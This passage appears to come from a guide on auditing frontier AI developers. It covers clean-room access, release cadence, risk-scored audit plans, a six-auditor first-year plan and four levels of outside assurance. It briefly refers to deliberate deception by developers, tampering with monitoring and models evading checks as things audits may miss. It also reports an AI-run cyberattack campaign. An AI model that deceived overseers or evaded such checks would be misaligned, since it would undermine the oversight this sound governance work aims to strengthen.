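| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | Logs, evaluation results, model weights | Whether a technical control works |

If auditors can't see enough evidence, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss-120b from documents, without the weights. That review supports a conclusion about the method but not about how dangerous the model is.

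The technical category includes both model weights and ordinary logs, so it is too broad to be a good guide to secrecy. Few audits require anyone to handle the weights. An auditor can check that the company released the same model it tested by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two files, and needs the access records to check who copied the weights.

Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access to protect material that is dangerous to leak. General auditors would read policies on ordinary company systems, while a few technical auditors would examine red-teaming logs or weights in a clean room. A clean room is a computing environment that has no outside network, clipboard or external drives and records everything the auditors do. A company can also limit auditors' time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of two models.

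A clean room's logs create another problem, because they would show an evaluation team what the auditors were looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, argues that a company shouldn't be able to watch auditors' tests, because it could then prepare for them. Someone outside the audited team should therefore keep the logs and open them only if there is reason to suspect a leak.

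### Auditing a company that keeps releasing models

Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major release every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit of a single release would cover about one in three.

Releases are now more frequent, though how much more depends on what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates and gives yearly rates, as of June, of six releases for Anthropic, five for OpenAI and four for Google. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, uses a looser count. It lists eight flagship models from Anthropic in the 265 days to September 22, with an average gap of 46 days in the first half of the year and 26 days since.

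| Count | Days between releases | Releases a year | Share seen by an annual audit of one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Gomez and colleagues | 110 | 3.3 | 30% |
| SwiftAlerts, Google | 91 | 4 | 25% |
| SwiftAlerts, Anthropic | 61 | 6 | 17% |
| 新智元, Anthropic, January to September | 33 | 11 | 9% |
| 新智元, Anthropic, since mid-year | 26 | 14 | 7% |

Other developers are also releasing models faster, as Anthropic is. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the same week in September.

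Customers also switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life at six weeks. If this means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it would fall by about two-thirds in the ten weeks that two auditors need for an audit of 100 person-days. Vercel's customers are software developers, who may switch models more readily than other users.

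These figures are a problem for audits of a single model. They are less of a problem for audits of the release process, because auditors can check the records of every release. Suppose a developer released 11 models in a year and skipped a required test on two of them. An auditor who examines one release at random has an 18% chance of finding the lapse, and one who examines four has a 62% chance. Checking the records of all 11 would reveal both lapses if the records are accurate. A sensible annual audit would include this quick check for every release and examine three or four in depth.

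Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year but may leave low-risk ones for two or three years. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident, because each audit takes evaluators and engineers away from their own work. They recommend a narrower review of six to eight weeks for an unexpected problem. Even that is longer than the recent gap between Anthropic's model releases, so an urgent concern about a release should go to the stress-testing team first.

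Continuous auditing uses software to run checks automatically, such as sending a daily test message through every route to a model. This software can fail, and so can any program that checks it, which Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress". Auditors could test the daily check by occasionally switching off the classifier on a test route and seeing whether the alarm goes off. The first line should be responsible for the daily check, because auditors who ran it would be auditing their own work.

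Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change. For example, the finding that all 40 routes to a model have working classifiers would expire when engineers add a 41st. This is better than an arbitrary expiry date, but it works only if engineers tell the auditors about the new route.

### Making a risk-based plan

Risk-based planning means spending the most effort where serious harm is possible and the controls may not be working. It has five steps:

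1. **List what the team could audit.** Gomez and colleagues suggest tracing how a harm could happen and noting each control along the way. For a cyberattack by a customer, these include the capability evaluation, the classifiers, the monitoring and the incident response. The list should also include unreleased models, versions made for particular customers and internal tools, because auditors can easily concentrate on the best-behaved public product.
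2. **Score each item.** A simple method multiplies the harm a failure could cause by the doubt about whether the controls work.
3. **Propose a plan to the board.** The board must approve the plan and any significant changes. The chief audit executive must also tell it about limits on staff or access, and explain why any high-risk area is missing.
4. **Carry out the audits.** The auditors check whether each control is well designed and then whether it worked in practice.
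5. **Track the repairs.** Each report must name the people responsible for fixing the problems and give a planned date. Auditors must confirm that the repairs happened. If managers miss the date, the auditors must get an explanation, and the chief audit executive must decide whether the delay means that senior management has accepted too much risk.

The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, but a fast-changing company may need to update its plan quarterly or monthly. Gomez and colleagues point out that updating a plan costs much less than doing more audits. They cite Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks as an example of how quickly risks can change. In August 2025, people were still closely directing attacks that used Anthropic's model, but by November the company had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

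The scores look more precise than they are. On a five-point scale, a harm scored five might be a thousand times worse than one scored four, but it raises the product by only 25%. The team should therefore look at every area with the highest harm score, even if its controls seem good.

Managers can also steer auditors away from an area by expressing confidence in it. The IIA advises auditors to rely on management's information about risks only once they have concluded that the company manages risk effectively. A first-year team hasn't had the chance to reach that conclusion, so it should score the risks itself.

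### A first-year plan for six auditors

Suppose the six auditors each work 220 days a year, for a total of 1,320 person-days. The chief audit executive sets aside 200 for planning, management and reports to the board, 120 for training, 100 for checking that problems have been fixed, and 150 for urgent reviews. An urgent review that occupies two people full-time for six to eight weeks uses 60 to 80 person-days, so the reserve covers about two. The remaining 750 person-days are enough for eight planned audits averaging about 94 days each, which is within the 80 to 100 days allowed by the sample plan in Gomez and colleagues.

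The scores and days below are illustrative. Each score is the possible harm multiplied by the doubt about the controls, both rated from one to five.

| Area | Score | Person-days | How to treat the stress-testing team's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on every route to a model | 5 × 4 = 20 | 120 | Rely on its attacks to judge how strong the classifiers are, but check coverage directly |
| Staff use of unreleased models | 4 × 4 = 16 | 110 | Rely on its attacks on the monitoring after repeating a few |
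| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5 × 3 = 15 | 140 | Rely on its repeat tests, except of evaluations it helped to build |
| Security of model weights | 5 × 3 = 15 | 110 | Hire outside security testers instead |
| Incident detection and response | 4 × 3 = 12 | 80 | Rely on its planted-fault results if the sealed records match |
| Release decisions and information for the board | 4 × 3 = 12 | 70 | Audit it by tracing its objections to the directors |
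| The stress-testing team | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60 | Audit its independence, access and records |
| Facts in the risk report | 3 × 3 = 9 | 60 | Audit its review by tracing a sample of claims to the original evidence |

The audit of the stress-testing team should come first, even though its score is only 12, because four other audits rely partly on the team's work. Three auditors could finish it in four weeks. They would check whether the team can get the transcripts and computing power it needs, whether managers have edited its findings, and whether someone else could repeat its tests from its notes. If the audit finds problems, the auditors will have to do more testing themselves and drop another item from the plan.

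The most serious omission is the training software, with a score of 4 × 4 = 16. Google and Anthropic have both accidentally trained models on the models' own written reasoning. But in this example neither researcher knows the training code well enough to audit it, and the employees who do would be auditing their own work. The chief audit executive has to tell the board about this gap, and the directors might reasonably decide to pay for an outside specialist.

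The plan also leaves out exemptions for trusted users (9), the physical security of data centres (8) and the whistleblowing channel (6). The team will audit the exemptions next if it has time. The company has an outside security certification for its data centres, which the auditors should read before relying on it. The whistleblowing channel is new and has received few reports, so the auditors would have little to test, though they should ask why so few people have used it.

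### Outside assurance and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Their objection is fair if a company wants the public or an insurer to trust the result, but the directors still need someone inside who can keep checking. The researchers propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits, though their cost estimates are very uncertain.

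| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, internal safety arguments and staff | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems |
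| 3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

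They recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought Level 1 was already possible and Level 2 would be ready by mid-year. With heavy investment, Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year.

METR's team inside Anthropic has the continuing access found at the higher levels, but it has no known authority to examine everything, so it does not meet Level 3.

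The levels make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a thorough audit. But the descriptions of what each level can find are predictions, not measured detection rates, and a poor auditor with full access may find less than a good one with limited access. Planting faults for auditors to find could help measure those rates. Many contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of outside auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

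### Coordinating internal and external work

Internal auditors and outsiders can waste time testing the same control twice. The IIA suggests an assurance map, which lists the company's main risks and who has checked each one. The map also shows which risks nobody has checked.

However, a map can make unchecked claims look well supported. Suppose a company tells an outside reviewer that its classifiers cover all traffic, and the reviewer accepts this. The internal auditors then cite the outside review and skip their own test, and the risk report cites both. The board then has three documents that agree, but nobody has checked the server records.

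To prevent this, the map should record who examined the original evidence for each claim, what they saw and when. If the only source is a manager's statement, the claim should count as unchecked, however many reports repeat it. Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors who rely on someone else's work must document why and remain responsible for their own conclusions.

Each side should also retest some of the other's work and choose the sample itself. Suppose internal audit has approved 40 claims and an outside reviewer retests eight at random. If ten of the 40 are wrong, the reviewer has a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is 36%. Random retests are likely to expose generally careless auditing but can easily miss one or two errors, so the reviewer should also retest every claim that is essential to the safety conclusion.

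A firm that helps with the internal audits shouldn't also provide the outside assurance on them. The chief audit executive and the outside reviewer should be able to talk without managers present. The reviewer should also receive the internal auditors' full reports and working papers, with redactions only where a leak would be dangerous. Otherwise, managers who control what passes between the two could let each believe that the other had tested the training code.
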